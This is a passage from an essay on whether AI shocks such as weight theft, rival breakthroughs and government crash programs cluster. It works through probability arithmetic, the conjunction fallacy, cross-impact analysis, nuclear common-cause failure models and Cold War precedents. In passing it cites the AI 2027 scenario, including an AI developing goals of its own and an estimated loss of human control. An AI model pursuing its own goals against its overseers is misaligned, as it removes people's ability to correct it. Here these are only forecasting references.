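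An open release gives outsiders much the same thing as a weight theft. Here the release and the rival breakthrough are a single event, so it makes no sense to ask whether one caused the other. Counting it as both a leak and a breakthrough would produce a perfect correlation that came entirely from the double counting.

The players' responses were mostly defensive. Their proposals for protecting critical infrastructure ranged from limiting access to the model to simulating attacks on vital systems. They also discussed whether to share intelligence only with close partners or more widely, perhaps even with adversaries, and whether to use the crisis to pay for lasting improvements. The priorities that Shamir and colleagues list do not include a crash program to build a better model.

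The exercise shows that a rival can catch up without officials wanting to speed up their own side, at least when the main worry is misuse. It doesn't show that Europeans would never race. The organisers presented the rival as a problem of crime and weak safeguards, and a Chinese military model might have produced a very different discussion.

The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent much of their time debating whether the attacks amounted to one when they could have been responding. International negotiations moved too slowly to help. Shamir and colleagues report that participants wanted thresholds agreed in advance. Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025), in *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, likewise want policymakers to set up a framework for decisions about AI-enabled cyberattacks now, before the timing and exact capabilities are known.

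A threshold would also speed up the government's response to a shock, because officials who have already agreed what to do when an attack passes a certain size can act within hours. With such a threshold, the Robot Insurgency players would have had to name a culprit within hours, a week before the evidence arrived.

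## How to calculate whether shocks are linked

To find the chance that a weight theft, a rival breakthrough and a crash program all happen in the same year, multiply three probabilities. With A for the theft, B for the breakthrough and C for the crash program:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) · P(B given A) · P(C given A and B)

The chance that all three shocks happen in the same year is P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B), where A is a weight theft, B is a rival breakthrough and C is a government crash program. P(B given A) is the chance of a breakthrough in a year that also has a theft. This formula, the chain rule, holds for any three events in any order. If the shocks are independent, P(B given A) equals P(B), and P(C given A and B) equals P(C). Anyone who joins the shocks into one story is in effect claiming that the last two factors are a good deal larger than that.

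### Ten per cent a year

Suppose each shock has a 10% chance of happening in any given year. The figures in this example are chosen to make the arithmetic easy and are not estimates.

If the shocks are independent, all three happen in 10% × 10% × 10% = 0.1% of years, or one year in a thousand.

Now suppose the three shocks share a cause. AI improves unusually quickly in a fifth of years, and in those fast years each shock has a 40% chance. In other years each has a 2.5% chance. Each shock still happens in 10% of years overall (8% from the fast years and 2% from the rest), and none of them affects the others. But all three happen in 6.4% of fast years, and so in about 1.3% of all years, about thirteen times as often as if the shocks were independent.

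The trigger version has no fast years. A theft happens in 10% of years, half of those years also see a rival breakthrough, and when both have happened the government starts a crash program 40% of the time. All three shocks therefore happen in 10% × 50% × 40% = 2% of years. To keep the other two shocks at 10% overall, the chance of a breakthrough has to be 5.6% in years without a theft, and the chance of a crash program has to be 8.4% in years when the other two haven't both happened.

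The table shows what 1,000 years would look like in each version, with rounded figures.

| | No shocks | One shock | Two shocks | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 729 | 243 | 27 | 1 |
| Common cause | 785 | 143 | 59 | 13 |
| Triggers | 778 | 163 | 38 | 20 |

Every row contains 300 shocks. Linking them only moves them into the same years, which leaves more years with none, so the chance of at least one shock in a year falls from 27% to about 22% in both linked versions. A government that believes shocks are linked should expect more quiet years and much worse bad ones. Over a decade, the chance of at least one year with all three shocks is 1% if they are independent, 12% with the common cause and 18% with triggers. These decade figures assume that each year is independent of the others, which is a rough assumption because real fast years would probably follow one another.

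The chain rule can't distinguish the two linked versions, common-cause and trigger, because conditional probabilities don't show what causes what. In the common-cause version, the calculation is 10% × 32.5% × 39.4%. Learning of a theft more than triples the chance of a breakthrough there, even though the theft doesn't cause one. This is because 80% of thefts happen in fast years, so a theft is good evidence that the year is fast. In the trigger version, the chance of a theft given a breakthrough is also 50%, although the breakthrough never causes the theft.

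The versions give different results when somebody intervenes. Suppose perfect security stops every theft. In the common-cause version, the chances of a rival breakthrough and a crash program stay at 10% each. In the trigger version, they fall to 5.6% and 8.4% respectively. So even if theft is a trigger, stopping it leaves more than half of the breakthroughs and most of the crash programs, because in this example they have other causes too.

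### What might make a year fast

The best candidate for a common cause is AI that is good at hacking, because it could raise the chance of all three shocks.

More capable AI makes weight theft easier. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding et al., 2026) argues that defenders have long relied on the scarcity of skilled attackers, who saved their tailored attacks for valuable targets. AI agents can look for flaws across thousands of targets and be profitable even if they rarely succeed. AI labs were always valuable enough to attract skilled attackers, so the change probably matters less for their main servers than for the suppliers, contractors and home computers around them.

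A model that can hack is also more worth stealing, because the thief can use it as a weapon immediately and its coding skill makes it more useful for AI research. Astral Codex Ten expects intense pressure on governments to step in once AI masters cyberwarfare, and expects fear of a rival's automated hackers to weaken the case for a pause. It predicts that governments will control AI companies closely, like uranium miners, without fully nationalising them, so stepping in isn't the same as a crash program.

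A common cause makes shocks cluster only if it is uneven over time. *The AI Security Landscape*, by the AI industry body Frontier Model Forum, reports that agents can now carry out complex cyber tasks on their own, including finding new vulnerabilities, but that the improvement follows long-term trends and wasn't a sudden jump. In early 2025, for example, researchers used the trend in scores on a software engineering test to predict a rise from roughly 60% to 87% within about a year, and they were largely right. If hacking skill rises this steadily, all three shocks become more likely each year, but nothing in particular pushes them into the same few months.

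Steady progress can produce sudden reactions. In *AI 2027*, research speeds up for months before the White House becomes alarmed. A thief might likewise wait until a model is worth the risk of stealing. If thieves and officials react at similar levels of capability, steady progress could prompt both to act at about the same time, but it won't if officials take a year longer to notice.

A shrinking lead may also link the shocks. When the gap is three months, one good idea can put the follower in front, so the leader's government has reason to worry and the follower's has reason to think that one big push could win. Astral Codex Ten describes the extreme case, in which both countries expect superintelligence to decide everything and whichever is about to come second is tempted to do something drastic first, possibly including strikes on datacenters. The effect on theft is less clear, because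 a model that is only three months ahead is less valuable to steal. A shrinking lead therefore links breakthroughs to crash programs more clearly than it links either of them to theft.

Labs also share chips, staff and methods. A flaw in software that several labs use could let an attacker into all of them. A researcher who changes jobs, or a published technique, can give two labs the same advance at about the same time. To outsiders this looks like a rival breakthrough, and it may lead them to suspect theft. A blockade that cut off chip supplies would hit every lab at once and could push several governments into emergency programs.

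### Feedback and links that work against each other

The chain rule treats each shock as happening once or not at all, but a later shock can make an earlier kind more likely. A crash program gathers the best researchers and models in one place, which gives foreign spies a better target. A breakthrough produces better AI, which improves hacking. If each shock set off half of another shock on average, one theft would lead to an average of two shocks, including the theft itself (1 + ½ + ¼ and so on). If the average reached one, the chain would continue until an outside constraint, such as a treaty or a chip shortage, stopped it.

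Other links are negative. In *AI 2027*, the first theft leads OpenBrain to restrict the data leaving its datacenters, which prevents the next theft. A crash program can make a rival breakthrough less likely by keeping research secret, so that competitors no longer learn from published papers.

A theft can make two other shocks more likely even though those two shocks are negatively linked to each other. Suppose that the owner notices half of all thefts. A noticed theft leads to sabotage and tighter security, so the thief achieves a breakthrough only 20% of the time, but the alarmed government starts a crash program 40% of the time. For an unnoticed theft, the figures are 50% and 10%. On average, a theft is followed by a breakthrough 35% of the time and by a crash program 25% of the time. Multiplying these averages implies that both follow 8.75% of thefts, but the right figure is 6.5% (half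 of 20% × 40%, plus half of 50% × 10%), because noticed thefts are more likely to start a crash program and less likely to produce a breakthrough.

These figures, also illustrative, leave out the possibility that the breakthrough alarms the government, as it does in the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario. If 40% of unnoticed thefts that lead to a breakthrough also lead to a crash program, then 14% of all thefts are followed by both. An estimate of the whole sequence therefore depends heavily on how officials would respond to a sudden foreign success they can't explain.

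### Why a story with reasons feels likely

Adding a detail to a story can never make it more probable, because whenever the longer story comes true, the shorter one does too. People often judge the longer story more likely anyway, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

In 1983, Tversky and Kahneman reported an experiment on 115 participants in a forecasting congress held in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that Russia would invade Poland and that the two countries would completely suspend relations, both in 1983. Both groups chose from nine options, from less than 0.01% to 50% or more. The average answer (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension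 alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the suspension together.

Each group saw only one version. *Conjunction Fallacy* explains that this kept anyone from reading "suspension" as "suspension without an invasion", which would have been a reasonable reading if the two versions had appeared side by side.

Undergraduates made the same mistake. They estimated a 2.2% chance of a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and a 3.1% chance of a Californian earthquake causing such a flood.

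People seem to overestimate the probability of two events together largely because they see a causal link between them. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, 58% of students thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. When the age belonged to a second, unrelated man, the share fell to 29%. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it natural to judge how likely the effect is given the cause, and that this higher number then raises their estimate for the two together.

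Readers of a story about linked shocks are in the same position. They naturally ask whether a government would start a crash program after a theft and a rival breakthrough, and in the trigger version above the probability of that is 40%. The probability of all three events happening is 2%. A convincing link makes the two probabilities easier to confuse, so scenarios with carefully argued causes carry more of this risk than clumsy ones.

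Some of the forecasters who saw the short version had perhaps not thought of Poland, while the longer version reminded others of a real way in which relations could collapse. If so, the higher estimate reflects information, and the mistake was the first group's in overlooking that possibility. One of Tversky and Kahneman's own results fits this reading. The average probability estimate was 0.22% for a 30% drop in American oil consumption and 0.36% for the same drop together with a dramatic rise in prices. The effect was smaller than in the Polish case, and Tversky and Kahneman speculated that this was because a big drop in consumption already brings high prices to mind.

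Both explanations are probably partly right, so scenarios still have a legitimate use. Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible or help set bounds on its probability, but could be "highly misleading" as the main way of estimating that probability.

The wording of the question also matters. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many such biases disappear when researchers ask about frequencies. *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, by Collins, reviews the dispute. Collins is sympathetic to Gigerenzer's programme but much less so to the attempt to discredit the original findings. Asking for percentages is not enough, since 65% of the students Tversky and Kahneman asked about heart attacks in that form still gave the more detailed group the higher figure. A count out of 1,000 imagined years, as in the table above, at least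 makes it easier to see that the years with all three shocks are a subset of the years with a theft.

### What multiplying leaves out

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus estimated the chance that the story in *AI 2027* comes true. He supposed that it needs eight unlikely developments, gave each a 5% chance, and treated them as independent "for simplicity", which gives about 4 in 100 billion. Marcus thought 5% was generous and that a collision with an asteroid was far more likely than the scenario.

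That number is tiny almost entirely because it assumes the steps are independent. A step that follows closely from earlier ones lowers a story's probability only a little. If the first step keeps its 5% chance and each of the other seven has an 80% chance once the steps before it have happened, the probability of all eight is about 1%, more than 200 million times larger.

The truth for *AI 2027* presumably lies between the two. A lab whose AI does excellent research is much more likely to find a better training method, so those steps are linked. Whether an AI develops goals of its own and whether a president orders a takeover also depend on other things, so a high probability for either needs a separate argument.

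*The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, discusses a forecast Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, reasoning that Trump had to pass six stages with a 50% chance at each. After Trump had passed four of them, the same method gave him a 25% chance, but prediction markets gave him 74%. Passing those four stages meant Trump was probably a stronger candidate than expected, so the estimates for the last two should have been higher.

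Yudkowsky adds that people find it hard to update far enough on a surprise they have only imagined. They also tend to give middling probabilities, so a sceptic who lists enough stages can make any outcome look impossible. And they forget alternative routes to the same outcome. For instance, a rival's test results could be frightening enough to set off a crash program without a theft.

For example, Marcus's list includes a step he doubted, that AI agents would be of much real help with AI research by the end of 2025. By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues judged the speed-up from AI to be ahead of the scenario's schedule. Anyone who had given that step a 5% chance now has to cross it off and revise the chances of the steps that depend on it.

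The chain rule is true, so a forecast can be broken into stages if each probability is conditional on the ones before it and the list includes only steps that the outcome needs. Yudkowsky's advice never to reason in this way goes too far. One commenter who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled that its best forecasters broke questions into stages all the time.

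*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* warns that assuming independence can also inflate estimates that at least one of several things will happen. If ten different shocks each have a 10% chance and are independent, the chance of at least one is 65%. If all ten depend on fast years in the way described above, it is 38%. Readers who treat dangers with a shared cause as separate risks will therefore overestimate the chance of at least one, but underestimate the chance of several in the same year.

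A single storyline also represents many similar ones. *AI 2027* has China steal Agent-2 in February 2027, and the chance of exactly that happening is tiny. Most of the details could change without affecting the argument, because a theft in June, or by Russia, could have much the same consequences. One of the scenario's writers thought the details of both endings were very likely wrong.

*Thoughts on AI 2027*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, calls the scenario unrealistically smooth. Reality will contain wild twists, such as a war or a scandal at a major company, but adding any particular twist would make the story less probable. The most likely single story can therefore differ from the typical outcome. MIRI put the loss of human control at the end of 2027 in the most likely story and around 2030 or 2031 in the median one, because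 surprises can slow things down more than they can speed them up.

For linked shocks, the claim to assess should cover a family of similar stories, not just the one in the scenario. "All three shocks within a year, in any order and by any country" is a fair version. But the family shouldn't be too wide. One that included every possible bad year would come true almost regardless of what caused what, so it would not help show whether the shocks were linked.

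### Asking experts about pairs of events

Cross-impact analysis is a way to get conditional probabilities from experts. *Cross-Impact Method* (Gordon, 1994) traces it to a board game that Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer made for an aluminium company in the mid-1960s. Each card described a future event and its probability, and players rolled a twenty-sided die to see whether it happened. If it did, they turned the card over and read how it changed the chances of other events. In 1968, Gordon and Hayward programmed the method on a computer, which could run it thousands of times and count how often each event occurred.

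To apply the method to the three shocks, a group of experts would first estimate the chance that each happens by a given date. They would then answer questions such as "If a theft happens, what is the new chance of a rival breakthrough?" for every pair in both directions, which makes six questions. For n events, the method needs n² − n of these judgments, so ten events need 90 and forty need 1,560. Gordon remarks that the experts are likely to tire before they finish.

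The computer turns each answer into a change in odds, which are the probability divided by one minus the probability. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9, and 50% is odds of 1 to 1, so a theft that raises the chance of a breakthrough from 10% to 50% multiplies the odds by nine. If another event also multiplies them by nine, the odds become 9 to 1, or 90%. The probability never passes 100%, however many events raise it. In each run, the computer picks an event at random, draws a random number to decide whether it happens, adjusts the odds of the others and repeats this for the next event. It uses a separate set of adjustments when an event doesn't happen.

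The method is good at exposing contradictions. Suppose an expert gives a theft a 30% chance, a rival breakthrough 10%, and a breakthrough after a theft 50%. The chance of a theft followed by a breakthrough would then be 15%, which is more than the 10% the expert gave for any breakthrough. Given the first two numbers, the chance of a breakthrough after a theft can't exceed 10% ÷ 30%, or 33%, so at least one of the three numbers has to change. Gordon considers learning from such contradictions one of the method's main benefits.

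The organisers also need to establish whether each starting probability already accounts for the other shocks. An expert who gives a rival breakthrough 10% has probably already allowed for the possibility of a theft. If the organisers treat that 10% as the chance without a theft and then add the theft's effect, they count it twice.

The method works with pairs of events, but Gordon acknowledges that real interactions may involve three or more. This limitation matters a lot for AI shocks. In the trigger version above, the crash program reacts only when a theft and a breakthrough both happen, and a table of pairs cannot represent that.

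The other problem arises when organisers use the simulation to test ways of preventing a shock. Gordon describes testing a policy by changing the probability of one event and running the simulation again. But if experts said that a theft raises the chance of a breakthrough because thefts tend to happen in fast years, the simulation will wrongly show that better security makes a breakthrough less likely. The organisers can reduce the problem by adding "a year of unusually fast AI progress" as a fourth event, which brings the number of questions to twelve, and by asking the experts what would happen if somebody deliberately stopped the theft.

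Dean's polls about how Washington would handle a theft already include two conditional questions of the right kind. Filling in the rest of the table would require people who know Chinese politics, AI research and American government to answer questions about the same dates, using the same definitions. A few published forecasts of single events can't fill it. Gordon also warns that nobody has proved people judge conditional probabilities better than unconditional ones. The Istanbul results are another reason for concern, because a plausible cause misled the forecasters.

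### Counting failures that share a cause

Engineers who study nuclear power plants face the same problem but have better data. A plant has spare pumps so that one failure does no harm. If two pumps each fail to start once in 1,000 attempts, and the failures are independent, both fail once in a million attempts. But a design error or a flood can disable both, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

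The usual way to allow for it is the alpha factor model, described by Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*. For a group of m similar components, the alpha factor for k is the share of all failure events in which exactly k of them failed from the same cause:

α_k = n_k ÷ (n_1 + n_2 + … + n_m)

Here n_k is the number of events with k failures. For one class of motor-driven pumps, the estimate of α_2 is about 1.1%. For the two pumps above, this means a double failure about once in 50,000 attempts, roughly twenty times as often as if the pumps failed independently.

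A newer version calculates separate alpha factors for different kinds of cause, including design, human error and the environment. For the same pumps, the figure is about 3.5% when the cause is environmental. Heat or debris affects everything nearby, while wear inside one pump usually affects only that pump. A similar split would suit AI shocks. A researcher with a grudge may cause one theft, whereas a jump in AI's hacking ability affects every lab and government.

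The equivalent measure for the three shocks is the percentage of years with at least one shock that have all three. In the illustrative example, this is 0.4% if the shocks are independent, 6% if they share a common cause and 9% if one can trigger another. These differences are large, but even with a common cause, all three shocks happen in the same year only about once in 78 years, so it isn't practical to wait for enough data to measure the link.

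Nuclear engineers partly solve this problem by also recording partial failures. Of the 164 common-cause events in the American database for 1997 to 2001, only 25 were complete failures. An equivalent record for AI would include attempted thefts, leaks of methods, leads that shrank by half, and emergency funding that fell short of a crash program, each with its date and probable cause. But nuclear data are also becoming scarce, with only 13 events recorded from 2017 to 2020, two of them complete. Ma and colleagues expect the estimates to become increasingly difficult.

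They also borrow data from similar equipment, which can mislead. When they calculated starting estimates separately for each type of component, those for pumps and generators were about 40% to 70% below the general estimates, and those for strainers were two to three times higher. Borrowing from history to estimate the links between AI shocks can mislead in the same way. In the winter of 1949–50, the news of a Soviet atomic bomb, the confession of an atomic spy and an American decision to pursue the hydrogen bomb fell within about five months. These count as one event with three shocks, and they involved a different kind of technology.

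The choice of what to group together can also exaggerate the links. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, warns that uncertainty about component groups, and about failures that spread between reactors, could lead to overestimates. Most of the data come from single reactors, and pumps in separate reactors are probably less closely linked than pumps in the same one. Likewise, figures from American labs that share staff and software would probably overstate the link between an American lab and a Chinese one.

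Alpha factors measure how often things fail together, so they don't distinguish a trigger from a common cause unless someone has coded the causes correctly. The most useful records for telling the two apart would be of thefts that failed through luck, such as an intruder caught because an engineer happened to be working late. A failed theft leaves any common cause in place but gives the rival nothing. If rival breakthroughs follow failed thefts about as often as successful ones, the theft itself matters little. If they mostly follow successful thefts, the theft is a trigger.

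Comparing years in which AI progressed at a similar speed would also help. In the common-cause version, a theft in a year already known to be fast leaves the chance of a breakthrough at 40%, but if thefts triggered breakthroughs, the chance would be higher. This comparison needs a much more precise measure of speed than METR's.

Comparing successful thefts with failed ones would work less well for crash programs, because a failed theft may alarm a government almost as much as a successful one. The labs and intelligence agencies that know about failed thefts also have good reasons to keep them secret.

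## Cold War cases of leak, rival breakthrough and crash program

Most of the secrets of 1949–50 are now public, so historians can work out what many officials in Washington knew on a given day. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. On 27 January 1950 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had worked on the American bomb, confessed in London to spying for Moscow. Four days later President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb. The officials who drafted the order's main points had finished before they heard about Fuchs, although the dates alone suggest that his confession provoked the order.

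### The argument that the Soviet test started

The US Air Force thought the Soviets would have an atomic bomb by 1952, the Army guessed 1960 and the Navy 1965, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. On 23 September 1949, Truman announced that the Soviets had already exploded one.

During the war, scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, had thought of a far larger weapon, the hydrogen bomb, which they called the Super. An atomic bomb splits heavy atoms. The Super would use an atomic bomb to fuse light ones, and in theory more fuel would always make a bigger explosion. Little had come of the idea by 1949. After Truman announced the Soviet test, Lewis Strauss revived it in a memo to the other four members of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran American nuclear work. Strauss (1949), in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, described that memo as the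 start of the debate. The Soviet test clearly triggered the debate, which could have gone either way.

The General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists led by J. Robert Oppenheimer that advised the commission, met at the end of October. It gave the Super a better than even chance of working within five years but opposed an all-out effort to build it. The weapon might need large amounts of tritium, a form of hydrogen that reactors could make only by producing less plutonium for ordinary bombs, and its effects could not be confined to military targets. Three of the five commissioners also advised Truman against it. *Atomic Shield*, the commission's official history by Hewlett and Duncan, describes a determined campaign for the Super by Strauss and Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy. McMahon told Truman that if the Soviets got the Super first,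 "catastrophe becomes all but certain".

R. Gordon Arneson, the State Department's atomic energy specialist, described in the Foreign Service Journal (1969) how the department argued about whether an American program would speed up a Soviet one. George Kennan, its leading expert on the Soviet Union, thought Moscow would hold back if Washington did, but later conceded he might have been wrong. Paul Nitze, who was about to succeed Kennan as head of planning, expected American work to speed up the Soviet effort but recommended going ahead anyway, because he thought the United States must not fall behind. Anyone who reasons as Nitze did will start a crash program knowing that it makes the rival's more likely. Kennan never knew how many atomic bombs his own country had, according to The New York Review of Books.

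By mid-January 1950 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, had told the Defense Secretary that they saw no need for a "crash" program but wanted to find out at once whether a hydrogen bomb could work. Arneson's paper for the State Department recommended much the same, and on 24 January he sent it to the other members of the special committee advising Truman.

### Who knew about Fuchs

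The table sets the progress of the decision beside the spread of the news about Fuchs.

| Date | The hydrogen bomb | Fuchs |
|---|---|---|
| 24 January 1950 | Arneson's paper goes to the special committee | The FBI and British intelligence are investigating him |
| 27 January | No change | He confesses, and the British embassy tells the State Department |
| 31 January | Truman accepts the committee's advice | The State Department knows, but the atomic energy commissioners do not |
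| 2 February | The commission starts to plan the work | The commissioners find out |
| 24 February | The Defense Secretary asks for an "all-out program" | Newspapers have been carrying the story for weeks |
| 10 March | Truman orders preparations for quantity production | McMahon's committee reads the full confession |

Arneson remembered that when the special committee met on 31 January, the Fuchs case was in the back of everyone's mind, "but not dominant". That can't be quite true of everyone. Hewlett and Duncan date the commissioners' discovery to 2 February, so David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman and the main opponent of the Super on the committee, apparently made his final plea without knowing about Fuchs. Arneson, who had known since 27 January, was writing nearly twenty years later. Even Dean Acheson, the Secretary of State, was still learning basic facts about the case on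 3 February, according to his memo of that day (Truman Library, 1950).

The committee's three members took their advice to Truman at about 12:35 and left before 12:45. In Hewlett and Duncan's account, Truman said that Soviet behaviour left no choice, and nobody mentioned Fuchs. Truman may have had some inkling of the case, but the advice he received was almost the same as Arneson's draft of a week earlier. The committee made one important change, dropping a promise to postpone any decision on production. It did so at the request of the Defense Secretary, Louis Johnson, who had favoured the weapon for some time.

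A different leak probably mattered more on the day of the decision. On 1 November, Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado had mentioned the Super on a local television program while complaining about scientists who leaked secrets. The *Washington Post* picked up the remark two and a half weeks later, and by January the story was on the front page of the *New York Times*. Truman told Lilienthal that a quiet review would have been possible without the senator's remark, but that there was now too much excitement to wait. The leak resembles the whistleblower's memo in *AI 2027*, which also forces the government to act in public. Truman may also have been softening the news for Lilienthal, since History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* suggests that he never really doubted what the decision would be. Arneson said in an interview for the Truman Library that the State Department's four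 main participants all felt there "really wasn't any choice".

### What the confession changed

In January, Truman ordered the commission to find out whether the weapon was feasible, at a pace to be settled with the Pentagon. He said publicly only that the commission would "continue its work". The effort became a crash program in March, and the confession did influence that change.

Robert LeBaron, who headed the Pentagon's liaison committee on atomic weapons, asked two generals what Fuchs could have given away. They concluded that he might have brought the Soviets much closer to a hydrogen bomb than anyone had believed. LeBaron took this to Louis Johnson, who asked Truman for an all-out program on 24 February. The Joint Chiefs, who had seen no need for one in January, supported the request. On 10 March Truman gave the work the highest urgency and told the commission to prepare for quantity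 production. The government then built five new reactors in South Carolina. Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, conclude that the Fuchs case "definitely influenced" the March order but leave open its effect on the January order.

Some of this would have happened anyway. On 2 February, three weeks before the Defense Secretary's request, LeBaron had pressed for more tritium than the tests required. The commission told Congress on 10 February that it already planned to produce more than that. On 1 March Henry Smyth, one of the commissioners, said he knew of no new intelligence that justified a change of plan. The confession helped the Pentagon get a program it largely wanted already, but the paper that Truman accepted on 10 March warned that there was no way to bring the essential tests forward.

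The two generals also seem to have been wrong about what Fuchs had given away. Fuchs knew the 1946 design, in which an atomic bomb would heat one end of a cylinder of liquid deuterium, a form of hydrogen, and the reaction would spread along it. Within months of Truman's order, calculations at Los Alamos showed that lighting the fuel would take far more tritium than planned, and that the fuel would probably lose heat faster than the reaction could produce it. In a secret history written in 1952, the physicist Hans Bethe judged that every important point of the 1946 plan had been wrong, and that a Soviet program based on it would have failed too. Bethe was defending Los Alamos against the charge of working too slowly, so he had a motive to play down the leak. Even a bad design can help a rival by showing that the other side takes the weapon seriously. Still, nobody in Washington could have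 known in February 1950 that the design would not work, and officials reacted to the danger as they saw it.

Hirsch and Mathews think the crash program may have caused a leak of its own. The design that worked squeezes the fuel to enormous density before it burns, and the mix of isotopes in the fallout reveals this compression. The first full test, in November 1952, spread that fallout through the atmosphere. Bethe thought that competent Soviet scientists could have worked out the secret from it, and that they would have needed about the three years that passed before the Soviet test of 1955. His argument doesn't establish that they actually did so, but the British did learn the principle this way, from debris of the 1955 Soviet test that the Americans had given them. A lab that releases a model takes a similar risk, since competitors can study its outputs.

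### The leak behind the breakthrough

Fuchs's spying had also helped bring about the Soviet test that started the argument. Gordon Dean, who became the commission's chairman in 1950, estimated that it sped up the Soviet atomic bomb by one to two years, according to *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*, a November 1950 newspaper report. Senators who heard FBI director J. Edgar Hoover testify that February put the gain at "many months", the New Zealand newspaper Press (1950) reported. The historian Richard Rhodes, in an interview in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nuclear Arms Race* collection, called the first Soviet bomb a "carbon copy" of Fat Man, the American bomb dropped on Nagasaki. In the extract in The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, Fuchs says he at first meant only to tell the Soviets that work on the bomb was under way.

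While it was still secret, the same leak therefore sped up the rival's breakthrough in the 1940s, and when it came to light in 1950 it hardened the American response.

Gordon Dean estimated that without Fuchs, the Soviet test would have come between August 1950 and August 1951. The Korean War began in June 1950, so Truman would have learned of the Soviet bomb during a war with a Soviet ally. It's hard to believe that Oppenheimer's committee would have had a better hearing then. Better security at Los Alamos would probably have delayed the rival breakthrough by a year or two without preventing it or the crash program.

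The confession came within days of Truman's order largely by chance. Fuchs appeared in Soviet messages from 1944 that American codebreakers had read. AFSA (1950), the armed forces' codebreaking agency, recorded that the FBI and British intelligence identified him in August 1949. Hoover told the senators that the FBI had been on the case for ten months, or since about April. On either account, the investigation was under way before Washington knew of the Soviet test. If the codebreakers had taken another year to read the messages, Truman would probably have given the same order in January and perhaps a milder one in March.

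### Sputnik and a gap that did not exist

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. This rival breakthrough involved no theft. A rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also carry a nuclear warhead to America, and anyone could follow the satellite by radio. A month later the Soviets put a dog into orbit. In December, when the United States tried to launch its own satellite, the rocket exploded on the pad in front of television cameras.

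Within a year of Sputnik, the United States created the Advanced Research Projects Agency to fund ambitious military research and NASA to run the civilian space program. Congress also voted about a billion dollars for education, mainly to train more scientists, engineers and linguists. The American missile program was already under way, since Eisenhower had given long-range missiles the highest national priority in 1955. The crash program in space began only in May 1961, when Kennedy committed the country to landing on the Moon, six weeks after the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth.

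Many Americans also concluded from Sputnik that the Soviets would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. In November 1957 a panel of experts that Eisenhower had appointed before the launch warned of grave danger within a couple of years. Intelligence agencies forecast hundreds of Soviet missiles, and Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. By September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, the agencies had cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, fewer than the United States had.

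Several people had reasons to keep the false belief in a missile gap going. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted of turning out missiles like sausages, the Air Force wanted more missiles, and Kennedy wanted votes. Eisenhower doubted the gap, partly because of photographs from secret spy flights, but could not explain why without revealing the flights. Spending didn't fall back once the truth was known, and the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

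Whether a rival breakthrough triggers a crash program may therefore depend more on what officials believe about the rival than on what the rival has done. The Manhattan Project also began largely from fear of a German bomb that was nowhere near completion. Governments could easily make similar mistakes about AI, since they usually learn about foreign models from test scores, company announcements and intelligence reports, all of which can mislead.

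### October 1964, when nothing followed

On 14 October 1964 Khrushchev's colleagues removed him from power. A British election the next day brought in a new government, and on 16 October China exploded its first atomic bomb. Someone reading the newspapers that week might well have looked for a connection between these events.

Khrushchev's removal and the Chinese nuclear test had very little to do with each other. His colleagues had been plotting for months, mostly over his failures at home and his erratic way of governing, while the date of the test depended on when the bomb was ready. The quarrel between Moscow and Beijing had led the Soviets to withdraw their help from the Chinese program in 1959, and it was also among the complaints against Khrushchev. That might explain why both events happened in the same decade, but not why they happened in the same week.

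Coincidences like this are easy to find afterwards. Two unrelated events that fall on random days of a year have about a 1.4% chance of landing within two days of each other. But 50 major events in a year make 1,225 pairs, and about 17 will be that close by chance. So two shocks in the same week are weak evidence that they are connected, unless someone had a reason to link those particular shocks beforehand.

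The Chinese test of 1964 was a rival breakthrough, at least in the sense that a hostile state gained the bomb, but it set off no American crash program. Secretary of State Dean Rusk had told the public two weeks earlier that a test might be coming, whereas the Soviet test of 1949 came years earlier than most forecasts had predicted. The Chinese test also had little immediate effect on the strategic position. The United States had about 30,000 nuclear weapons by then, up from 56 atomic bombs at the start of 1949, and China had no missile that could reach America.

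In 1949 the United States also had an obvious next weapon in the hydrogen bomb, a laboratory that could build it, and influential supporters who had been waiting for their chance. By 1964 the hydrogen bomb already existed, and no larger project stood ready. American officials had considered attacking China's nuclear sites and decided against it. After China's test, President Johnson appointed a committee on how to stop more countries from getting the bomb, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. The closest thing to an arms response was a 1967 plan for a limited missile defence, which officials justified by the threat from China.

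The contrast suggests asking, before a shock, how large the leader's advantage is and whether officials already have a program they want a reason to launch. In *AI 2027*, the lead is a few months and officials have already drafted contingency plans to take over datacenters, so the scenario resembles 1949 much more than 1964.

### What carries over to AI

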